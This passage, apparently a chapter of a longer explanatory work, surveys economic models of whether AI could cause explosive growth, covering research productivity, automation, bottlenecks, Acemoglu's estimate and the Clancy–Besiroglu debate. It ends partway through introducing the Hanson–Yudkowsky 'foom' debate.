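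### How research turns into growth

Economists usually describe technological progress with an idea production function, an equation that gives the growth of technology from research effort and the technology already reached:

growth rate of A = δ × A^(−β) × R^λ

A is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce from given amounts of labour and capital. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It could be below 1, because people working on the same problem often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 1, maintaining the same growth rate after A doubles takes twice as many researchers.

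Some earlier models in effect set β at zero, so that a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year, and doubling their number would double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this did not fit the record of the industrialised economies, where research effort had risen greatly without a matching rise in growth. With β above zero, growth stays constant only if extra effort exactly makes up for extra difficulty. That happens when λ times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A, so

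long-run growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The growth rate of technology therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and in the end on how fast the population grows. Jones, like Kremer before him, explained that the total number of researchers matters, rather than the number per person, because everyone can use the same idea.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth of various products, firms and industries with the number of people doing the research. They found that research effort had risen substantially while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. For example, it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years (quoted in Warsh, *The great productivity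 stagnation*). This means research effort must double every 13 years just to keep growth constant, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) explained.

Erdil and Besiroglu take from this work a value of about 0.32 for λ/β in the American economy. If research effort doubles every 13 years, it grows by about 5.4% a year. Multiplying that by 0.32 gives technological progress of about 1.7% a year, a normal rate for a rich country.

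With these numbers, a sudden increase in research has a surprisingly small effect. Suppose the country doubled its research staff overnight and then kept expanding it by 5.4% a year, and that λ is 1. Technology would at first improve by 3.4% a year instead of 1.7%. But the faster progress would use up the easier ideas sooner, and after 13 years the rate would be down to about 2.3%. The long-run result would be a level effect, meaning that technology would be about 25% better than otherwise but would grow no faster.

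If the number of researchers stopped growing instead, the same equation implies that progress would fall by half in about 19 years. Davidson thinks it is about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains recent steady economic growth. He therefore expects economic growth to slow this century as population growth slows, unless AI changes that. He found that most other explanations require some quantity to have a precise value, such as a β of exactly zero.

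### Machines that replace workers in production

Extra machines normally bring diminishing returns because there are too few people to run them. If machines can do every job, new machines also supply the labor needed to run them, and output is A × K, where K is the amount of capital and A is now the output one unit of capital produces in a year.

Suppose A is 0.3, so that $100 of machines produces $30 of output a year. People save and invest a quarter of that, which is $7.50, and $5 of machines wear out. The stock of machines grows by $2.50, or 2.5%, and so does output. If a better design doubles A to 0.6, investment rises to $15, the same $5 wears out, and the economy grows by 10% a year. This faster growth is permanent, whereas in Solow's model doubling A would raise output to a higher level, after which growth would return to its old rate.

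If A also keeps improving by 2% a year, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type I growth explosion, in which growth rises without limit but output is finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. A Type I explosion can be quite slow. With the numbers above, growth starts at 4.5% and takes about 75 years to pass 30%, even though machines do all the work from the start.

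Explosive growth will come sooner only if $100 of machines produces much more than $30 a year, which depends mostly on how cheaply a machine can do a worker's job. Ten days after the Extropians' debate about Vinge ended, Hanson (1998) announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that he had finally done a formal analysis of how such machines would affect growth.

The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds two kinds of computer to a standard growth model. Ordinary computers help people work, and intelligent ones replace them. Hanson assumed that people's labour accounts for 25% of production, ordinary computers for 2%, and other capital, including education, for 50%. General technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. His formula for steady growth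 divides the sources of growth by the share of production that cannot expand through investment:

- With human workers, growth is (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02), or about 4.3%.
- With machine workers, growth is (1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or about 45%.

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. About half of the tenfold increase in the growth rate (somewhat more than half on a logarithmic scale) comes from the numerator of the fraction, because falling computer prices now affect 27% of production instead of 2%. The rest comes from the denominator, because investment can now increase labour. Growth in this version moves to a much higher rate and stays there.

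Hanson called his assumptions conservative, and in some ways they were, since he assumed diminishing returns even when every input increased together. But his result is sensitive to them. The doubling time fell below six months if he raised the shares of production by a fifth, and rose to 27 months if customers insisted on human workers for jobs worth 5% of production.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, so that producing more makes later production cheaper. In this version, shifting less than one percentage point of production from people to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and shifting a full point made growth accelerate without limit. It is hard to believe that so little automation would have such an effect. The numbers he chose to match past growth put this version so close to the point at which growth accelerates that a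 tiny change takes it past that point. He based his main conclusions on the steadier version.

Erdil and Besiroglu made a similar calculation that assumed no technological progress, even in computers. They started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and calculated that hardware able to match it costs about $15,000. The United States has $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $420,000 of capital for each worker. If $15,000 could buy the equivalent of another worker, adding one would cost far less than the capital each worker uses now. They found that output would grow by more than 30% a year if people saved at least 20% of it, which is close to what Western countries have saved in the past. In the simple model, this is like raising A from 0.3 to about 1.5.

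The calculation assumes that AI software uses hardware as efficiently as a brain does. If the software needed ten times as much hardware, a digital worker would cost $150,000, and the same saving rate would produce growth of only about 6% a year. Delays of a few years between investing in digital workers and getting them make much less difference. The argument therefore depends heavily on the cost of a digital worker, which is still uncertain because no current system can fully replace a typical worker.

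### Machines that replace researchers

Aghion and colleagues also consider a case in which people still make all the goods but machines do all the research. Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output can be used to build more research machines. Research effort therefore tends to rise with the level of technology, A.

If the two rise exactly in step, R in the idea production function can be replaced by A:

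growth rate of A = δ × A^(λ − β)

Growth now depends on which exponent is larger, λ or β. If β is larger, problems get harder faster than research effort grows, and progress slows down. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, each improvement speeds up the next.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first takes ten years, they all fit into about 77 years, which is a Type II explosion. The first ten doublings, which improve technology about a thousandfold, take 58 years, and all the others take the remaining 19. If β were 1.2 instead, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

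The estimated ratio for the whole American economy is 0.32, far below the level needed. This means that β is about three times as large as λ, so machines that replaced only researchers would not set off an explosion in general technology, though they could still raise growth for a time.

Computer chips look very different. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace doubled only a little over four times. If λ is 1, this implies a β of about 0.2, well below the threshold. The eighteenfold rise in research staff is usually evidence of how hard progress has become, but it bought an improvement of more than a millionfold. A technology can therefore pass the test even if the economy as a whole fails it. (Whether AI software passes it is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

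β might also be lower for machines than it has been for people. Aghion and colleagues discuss two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is the burden of knowledge. Young scientists have to learn more and more before they reach the limits of a field, and an AI system that could absorb far more than any person might avoid much of this problem. The other is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, like anglers emptying a pond. AI could make better anglers, the economists write, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". It is hard to tell from past research how much each reason matters, because people did nearly all of that research.

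They also describe an intelligence explosion that starts in software, as Yudkowsky expected. Even if an AI system's intelligence became unlimited, output might not, since making most things also requires physical work. Output would explode only if the system could also keep finding ways to improve physical work. They add this to their equations as an assumption, which the intelligence explosion does not guarantee.

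### The two feedbacks together

The case for explosive growth is strongest when machines replace people in both production and research. If an economy has 1% more capital and 1% more research effort than it would otherwise have had, the extra research raises A by 0.32% in the long run. While people do most of the work, the extra capital raises output by only about a third of 1%, so output rises by about 0.65% in total. If the economy reinvests that gain, it has 0.65% more capital and research effort in the next round, which raises output by about 0.42%. The gains shrink each round and eventually stop.

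If machines do all the work, 1% more capital also means 1% more workers, so output rises by 1%. Better technology brings the total increase to 1.32%. The next round raises output by about 1.74%, and each later round adds more than the last. Growth accelerates even though β is three times as large as λ, because the economy can increase research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

More generally, Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if λ/β plus the percentage by which 1% more capital raises output is greater than 1. With λ/β at 0.32, 1% more capital only has to raise output by more than 0.68%. Land and other inputs in fixed supply could therefore account for almost a third of production without preventing acceleration, assuming capital can partly substitute for them.

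Davidson uses the same reasoning to explain why growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating after about 1880, when the demographic transition broke the link between output and population. If AI systems could do people's jobs, extra output would once again lead to extra workers. Davidson thinks the increasing difficulty of research was probably not the main reason growth stopped accelerating, though he remains unsure. In several of the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept rising with output.

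Machines might not have to do everything. Aghion and colleagues work out how much automation is enough if the elasticity of substitution is 1, so that plenty of one input can partly make up for a lack of another. Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half of those in research. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output and capital by 2%, because a richer economy builds more machines. The extra capital raises effective research effort by 1%, which improves technology by a further 0.32%. Since this is less than the original 1%, the process fades. Their condition, with the American estimate of 0.32 for λ/β, gives these results:

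| Share of production tasks done by machines | Share of research tasks done by machines | Further improvement in technology from an initial 1% | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | 0.16% | No |
| One third | All | 0.48% | No |
| Three quarters | Three quarters | 0.96% | No, but only just |
| Four fifths | Four fifths | 1.28% | Yes |

The threshold is about 76% if automation advances equally in both. Automating all research while production stayed as it is would not be enough.

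The threshold would disappear if the elasticity were below 1, because the remaining human tasks would limit growth. This objection has a large literature. Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity below 1 is the more natural assumption. They point out that if it were above 1, ordinary investment in machines would already be enough to make growth explode without further automation, and growth has not exploded.

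Even then, automation could raise growth for as long as it continued. Suppose machines take over 5% of the remaining research tasks every year. The same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which, if no task can substitute for another, is equivalent to increasing their number by 5% a year. With a ratio of 0.32, this would add 1.6 percentage points to technology's annual growth rate, nearly doubling it. A single burst of automation that then stopped would raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

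### Extreme acceleration without a technological jump

These models show why very fast growth does not require a discontinuity in technology. Suppose machines can already do all production and research, and research effort rises in step with output. Assume also the earlier figures of 25% saving, 5% depreciation and an A of 0.3, with technological progress starting at 1.7% a year, λ still at 1 and λ/β at 0.32. Output then grows by a little over 4% in the first year, about 10% a year after 30 years and more than 30% a year after about 50. By that point technology is improving by only about 6% a year, so individual machines improve faster than they do today but without a sudden leap. Most of the growth comes from the rapid accumulation of machines, which each improvement makes more productive.

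This example begins after the machines have learned to do everything, and one could object that learning to do everything would itself be the breakthrough. Hanson had an answer to this in 1998. In his model, computers gradually become cheaper and better, and nobody invents machine intelligence on a particular date. A steady fall in price can still cause a sudden jump in demand, because employers buy machines only once they are worth buying. Suppose a machine that could do a certain job costs ten times as much as a worker, and its price halves every two years. After about six and a half years the two cost the same. A year before that, the machine is 41% more expensive and nobody buys it. A year afterwards, it is 29% cheaper and employers want as many as they can get.

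If machines became cheaper than people at every job at once, the growth rate would jump. Hanson considered that unrealistic and built a second model with a range of jobs, in which computers first take those where people have the smallest advantage. Growth then rises more gradually, unless many jobs are close together in difficulty, like the plateau in his 2008 article. Once machines can do most jobs, wages may fall as quickly as computer prices, though people who own a constant share of the capital could still become much richer.

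Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that explosive growth could come from rapid automation, which could push growth above 30% for a few years through a one-time rise in the level of output.

Davidson expects explosive growth only from AI that speeds up automation across a very wide range of work, including research and putting new technologies to use. In 2021 he put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then produce explosive growth at more than a third, which gave an overall probability of more than 10%. Anyone who is now nearly certain that such AI will arrive, and who accepts his second estimate, would get an overall probability of more than a third.

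Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident, and put the odds that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. But they warn that the prediction applies growth models to conditions in which nobody has tested them. The estimate of 0.32 comes from an economy in which people do most of the research and growth has been fairly steady. The argument depends on that estimate still holding when machines do the research and output doubles every few years.

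## The view that bottlenecks and slow adoption keep growth ordinary

Many economists doubt that growth will explode, even if AI improves very quickly. They argue that the work machines do badly will limit what the economy can produce, and that companies will need years or decades to make good use of the machines they have. The first argument is about how far AI can raise output, and the second is about how long the rise will take. The growth rate depends on both. A fourfold rise in output adds about 15 percentage points to yearly growth if it happens over ten years, but less than three if it takes fifty.

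### How a scarce input limits output

How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution. Economists' usual formula for two equally important inputs is

Y = (½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are the inputs, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Suppose X₁ is thinking and X₂ is physical work. Both start at 1, so output does too. AI then makes thinking a thousand times more plentiful, while physical work stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1 / (½ × 1/1,000 + ½), or about 2. If the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes the square root of X₁ × X₂, and output rises to about 32.

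| Elasticity | Output after a thousandfold rise in one input | Highest output possible, however much that input rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other inputs is below 1, increasing thinking alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, a second thousandfold increase in thinking would raise output by only another 0.1%.

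Output can still approach the ceiling quickly. If thinking doubled every year and the elasticity were 0.5, output would grow by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and 3% in the fifth. A bottleneck therefore allows a short burst of explosive growth, which raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how the same problem affects prices. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' wages have to rise roughly in line with factory wages, or fewer people will become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

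A sector whose productivity doesn't grow can slow the whole economy. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide services, and people always want the two in the same proportions. Productivity grows by 4% a year in goods and not at all in services. At first, the economy grows by 2% a year. After 35 years, goods take a quarter as much labour to make, so four-fifths of workers are in services and growth has fallen to 0.8% a year.

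Spending also shifts away from whatever becomes plentiful. In the example with thinking and physical work, thinking at first receives half of all spending. Once it is a thousand times more plentiful, it is so cheap that it receives only 0.1%, and further progress in thinking hardly affects total output. Farming has already undergone part of this shift. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and under 2% are now, so even a huge improvement in farming would add little to American growth.

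### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones, whose 1995 paper connected long-run growth to the number of researchers, has recently applied this reasoning to AI. He calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". The idea draws partly on Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production. Kremer named his theory after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*, however well its other parts worked.

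Jones's main historical example is the computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his point that the computer on an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person has still grown by about 2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

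(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. Paid cognitive work is, by their estimate, a third of GDP. Making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by just under a fifth with their preferred elasticity of 0.3, and would more than triple GDP with an elasticity of 0.75.

These figures leave out what the displaced workers do next. If they were equally good at the remaining jobs, those jobs would have about twice as much labour. Once investment had given everyone the usual equipment, output would be about 2.4 times its original level, even with an elasticity of 0.3. This is still a one-time increase in output, but it is much larger than a fifth.

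Some evidence supports the low elasticity. Most of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite for how easily capital replaces labour are between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates also capture firms automating whole tasks. They also find that the share of business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers have become vastly more powerful. Computing has become cheaper faster than people have found new uses for it, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1.

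Jones and Tonetti also explain why automation need not make output jump. In Hanson's model, demand for a machine could surge once it became cheaper than a worker. But when the two cost the same, a firm saves nothing by switching. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves faster than a person would. This argument assumes that machines improve smoothly. If a new AI system could suddenly do a job for a tenth of the old cost, output would rise as soon as firms adopted it.

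They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each does. If American firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. This makes automation a major source of ordinary growth, so continued automation does not by itself imply a break with the past.

They then simulate the future, with machines taking over tasks in both production and research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, the results are nearly the same whether machines can eventually do every task or will always leave 3% of them to people.

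If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model therefore does not rule out an economic singularity, but it suggests that growth would speed up over decades, with plenty of warning.

The historical estimates are uncertain because no statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate it, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was only half as fast as that estimate, the estimated lead of machines over workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

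In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey thinks the paper is a reasonable way to measure past automation but objects that almost nothing in its model is specific to AI. The model would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, so it gives people who expect AI to be unlike earlier machines little reason to change their minds.

### Slow adoption, from electric motors to AI

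Even a technology with no bottlenecks takes time to spread. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists were puzzled at the time that computers had not raised productivity, and he argued that electricity had once caused the same puzzle.

Power stations opened in American and British cities in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. A typical factory had one large steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. The first owners to use electricity often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

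The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy frames to hold up the shafts, so they could be lighter and have only one storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked, so most of the change had to wait until new ones were built.

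Electric motors supplied more than half of factory power by the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. Productivity growth in American manufacturing then rose by about five percentage points, and David linked roughly half of this increase to the spread of motors. The gains were large, but manufacturing was only part of the economy, and the rise did not last.

The productivity J-curve explains why a new technology may appear to reduce productivity at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company moves ten of its hundred employees from serving customers to working out how to use a new technology. Its sales fall, and measured productivity falls with them. The ten are building something valuable, but accountants usually treat their wages as a running cost instead of an investment. Years later,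 sales rise without any recorded investment, and productivity looks better than it is. A graph of measured productivity therefore dips before it climbs, like the letter J.

The same thing may be happening with AI. According to the IMF (2026), companies often record the cost of training models and building applications as current expenses. GDP figures therefore miss some of AI's wider benefits, while heavy spending on equipment exaggerates its immediate contribution. Weak productivity figures are consistent with large gains later, but also with those gains never coming.

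Company surveys show that AI adoption is fast compared with that of electricity but far from complete. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, the remaining firms would take about 13 years to start, though the pace is unlikely to hold steady because new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI to edit emails the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

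Programming is a better place to look for large effects, since AI is unusually good at it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not increase to match.

This looks like a bottleneck, because programmers also have to decide what to build, check the code and fix what breaks, and AI may have sped up those tasks less. If writing code and everything else were two equally important inputs, a 180% increase in the first would raise output by 30% with an elasticity of 0.3. The match with Jones and Tonetti's preferred number is partly luck, because nobody knows how important each input is. The gap might also narrow as companies reorganise, which would mean the cause was slow adoption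 instead of a lasting limit.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, made the best-known low estimate of AI's effects in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied four numbers to get the increase in total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets his numbers beside those of Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, who used the same formula:

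| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Total increase in productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Increase per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

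The first two numbers imply that AI will change only 4.6% of the economy within ten years. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so a 27% saving in labour costs makes each affected task about 14% cheaper. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives Acemoglu's answer, a level effect so small that it could easily fail to show up in official statistics.

The method is sensible for small changes. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more. But the method multiplies several inputs together, so moderate disagreements about each one compound. Aghion and Bunel's inputs are higher by factors of 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, which together make their estimate about ten times as large. They also compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and got 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

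Some of Acemoglu's numbers are out of date. He took the 23% from a study of computer vision, which is a small part of what AI now does. The 27% is an average from experiments in which workers used early AI tools to write or to answer customers, so it measures how much the tools helped people rather than what would happen if machines replaced them. With labour savings still at 27%, the formula would give a total gain of only about 14% even if AI could affect every task and every firm adopted it.

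A more basic limitation is that the formula covers only existing tasks. It leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the pace of research, and Acemoglu did not expect AI to transform science within ten years. His estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to what the AI of 2023 might do by 2034, but it is of very little use for predicting the effects of machines that could do most human work.

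Korinek and colleagues (2026) used a similar formula for three scenarios that run to 2030. According to the MIT Stone Center, productivity rises by 0.7% over six years in the modest scenario, 3.1% in the substantial one and 13.4% in the extreme one. Even the extreme scenario adds only about two percentage points a year to productivity growth, though more investment could raise GDP further.

### Very capable AI and 4–5% growth

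Sceptics about growth are no longer always sceptics about AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that the explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast.

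An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, so their baseline is hardly pessimistic. They suggest first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. A forecast of 16.6% annual growth implies that people will be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it cannot show that a forecast is wrong. Americans became about twenty times as rich in the 150 years after 1870, but someone in 1870 would probably have laughed at that forecast.

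Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that standard growth theory permits double-digit growth, and say that an undergraduate model with innocent-looking numbers can produce it. They argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

1. Machines automate work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
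4. AI does not help to cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

The second assumption raises Baumol's problem again. Some jobs are messy, some goods need scarce materials, and some services are valuable because a person provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that people want more of such services as they get richer. Once they have enough ordinary goods, they care more about relationships, status and owning what others cannot have. If so, spending will move towards the work machines are least able to take over, however good they become at everything else.

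The third assumption is more disputed. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Consumers would then buy a smaller share, which could leave too small a market to reward further innovation in AI. This is a problem for models of explosive growth, because they depend on high reinvestment. But companies also buy from one another, and a smaller share of a rapidly growing economy could still be a larger market than today's.

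The five assumptions are not independent, since AI that could automate most jobs quickly could probably automate much of research too. A partial failure might also slow growth without stopping it. For example, growth might be 12% if everything went well and 8% if people insisted on human nurses and teachers.

Moll has bet on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win if American GDP per person does not grow by 15% or more, measured from its previous peak, in any year up to the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, but they may need a higher chance to make the bet worthwhile, because they would collect only in a world where they were probably much richer anyway. Even in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth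 would be well below 15% in 2033.

### Could AI also do the bottleneck tasks?

The obvious reply to all these arguments is that AI may learn to do the slow tasks too. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, who has written with Erdil on explosive growth, debated this point at length in *The Great Inflection?* (2023).

Besiroglu and Clancy debated whether economic growth would be at least ten times its twentieth-century rate for at least a decade once AI can do most or all of what people do, including running companies and designing experiments. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, and Clancy at 10–20%.

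Clancy began with a model of research in which every task must be done, so automation helps only by letting people concentrate on the tasks that remain. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while each task becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays constant, as it did in the twentieth century. For growth to accelerate, machines would have to take over tasks much faster or take over all of them.

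Besiroglu thought Clancy was making bottlenecks too strict. He argued that even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, AI could raise output ten to a hundred times. The constant-elasticity formula makes it possible to check this. Suppose machines do three-quarters of equally important tasks at almost no cost, and people spread out over the rest. Output then rises by a factor of 4^(1/(1 − σ)):

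- With no substitution between tasks, as in Clancy's model, output rises 4 times.
- With an elasticity of 0.3, it rises about 7 times.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises 16 times.
- With an elasticity of 0.7, it rises about 100 times.

Besiroglu's range therefore requires tasks to be easier to substitute than Jones and Tonetti assume. The speed matters just as much, because a sixteenfold increase would mean growth of about 20% a year if it took 15 years, but less than 10% if it took 30. Besiroglu expected the share of tasks AI can automate to rise from 20% to 90% within a few decades at most.

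*AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model from the research group Epoch AI that projects faster growth. With standard settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. This surprised even the people who built the model. Under the simpler formula with an elasticity of 0.5, automating 30% of tasks would double output, so growth would reach 20% a year only if the doubling took about four years or less.

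Clancy objected that people have been automating work for a long time, yet growth has remained steady. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and clerks who did calculations by hand, and the displaced workers moved to other jobs. Companies also had good reasons to automate whatever was still expensive. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines, such as electric motors, did narrow jobs and forced companies to reorganise around them. AI that could do everything a person can might take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes to the way companies work. Moll and Imas disagree, and argue that AI is different from adding a million new workers to the economy.

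Besiroglu also argued that bottlenecks could make the eventual change more sudden. In the example with thinking and physical work, output doubles when thinking becomes a thousand times more plentiful. If machines then made physical work a thousand times more plentiful too, output would rise from 2 to 1,000 times its original level. The harder it is to substitute one task for another, the more unused capacity builds up behind the last bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti's model partly supports this, since growth explodes only once machines take over the last weak links, though they expect this to happen gradually.

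Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", none strong enough to prevent explosive growth alone. Robots may be hard to build, and much of what workers know has never been written down, so AI might have to learn some jobs as slowly as an apprentice does. Crops take time to grow. Drugs, buildings and aircraft need official approval, and doctors and lawyers need licences. Some work, such as advertising against a rival, mostly cancels out what the other side does. The sectors that escaped these limits might improve explosively, but their products would become cheap and would soon make up only a small share of GDP.

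Besiroglu thought people could overcome many of these delays by spending more. For example, a rocket company could launch a hundred different designs at once instead of testing one a year. He thought the profits from AI might also create enough pressure to change the rules. He said a scarce material could stop growth only if it was essential, had no substitute and was so rare that even an enormous effort could not increase the supply tenfold. Clancy found these answers speculative, since each depends on AI being as powerful as Besiroglu expected.

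New goods complicate the argument further, because they can change what is scarce. A quartet cannot play faster, as Baumol said, but most people now hear quartets on recordings, and one recorded performance can reach millions. Similarly, a new product might replace a service that today looks like a permanent bottleneck. Elasticity estimates based on existing goods would not account for this. But people still pay a lot for live concerts, as Clancy pointed out, and if Imas is right about what rich people want, new goods may create bottlenecks as well as remove them.

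Neither side has persuaded the other since the 2023 debate. In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the sceptic from that debate writes that the same arguments are still going around, and suggests that they are too weak to change many minds. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces either a singularity or business as usual, depending on the assumptions.

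Besiroglu ended the 2023 debate by saying that any probability between 25% and 75% seemed fair given the evidence. Clancy proposed meeting again once GDP per person had tripled. That would take about 55 years at 2% growth, or six years at 20%.

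## Whether one invention or one firm can outrun the rest of the economy

Bottlenecks may keep the whole economy from growing quickly, but they do not prevent one firm from getting far ahead of the others. A company could take over most industries while total output grew at an ordinary rate, and growth could become explosive while thousands of companies shared the gains. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 in blog posts that *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up, which they called going "foom". Hanson expected the improvements to spread among many competitors.

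### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. Firms use tools to make other tools, which sometimes help improve the first ones. For instance, a better lathe makes better engine parts, and a better engine drives the lathe. If the loop is short and each tool greatly improves the next, the whole set can improve quickly. Hanson thought such bursts usually ran out soon. By his count, no more than three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

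UberTool thinks it has found the tools for another burst, and plans to spend millions of dollars improving them privately. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements for its own developers until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as investors, that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

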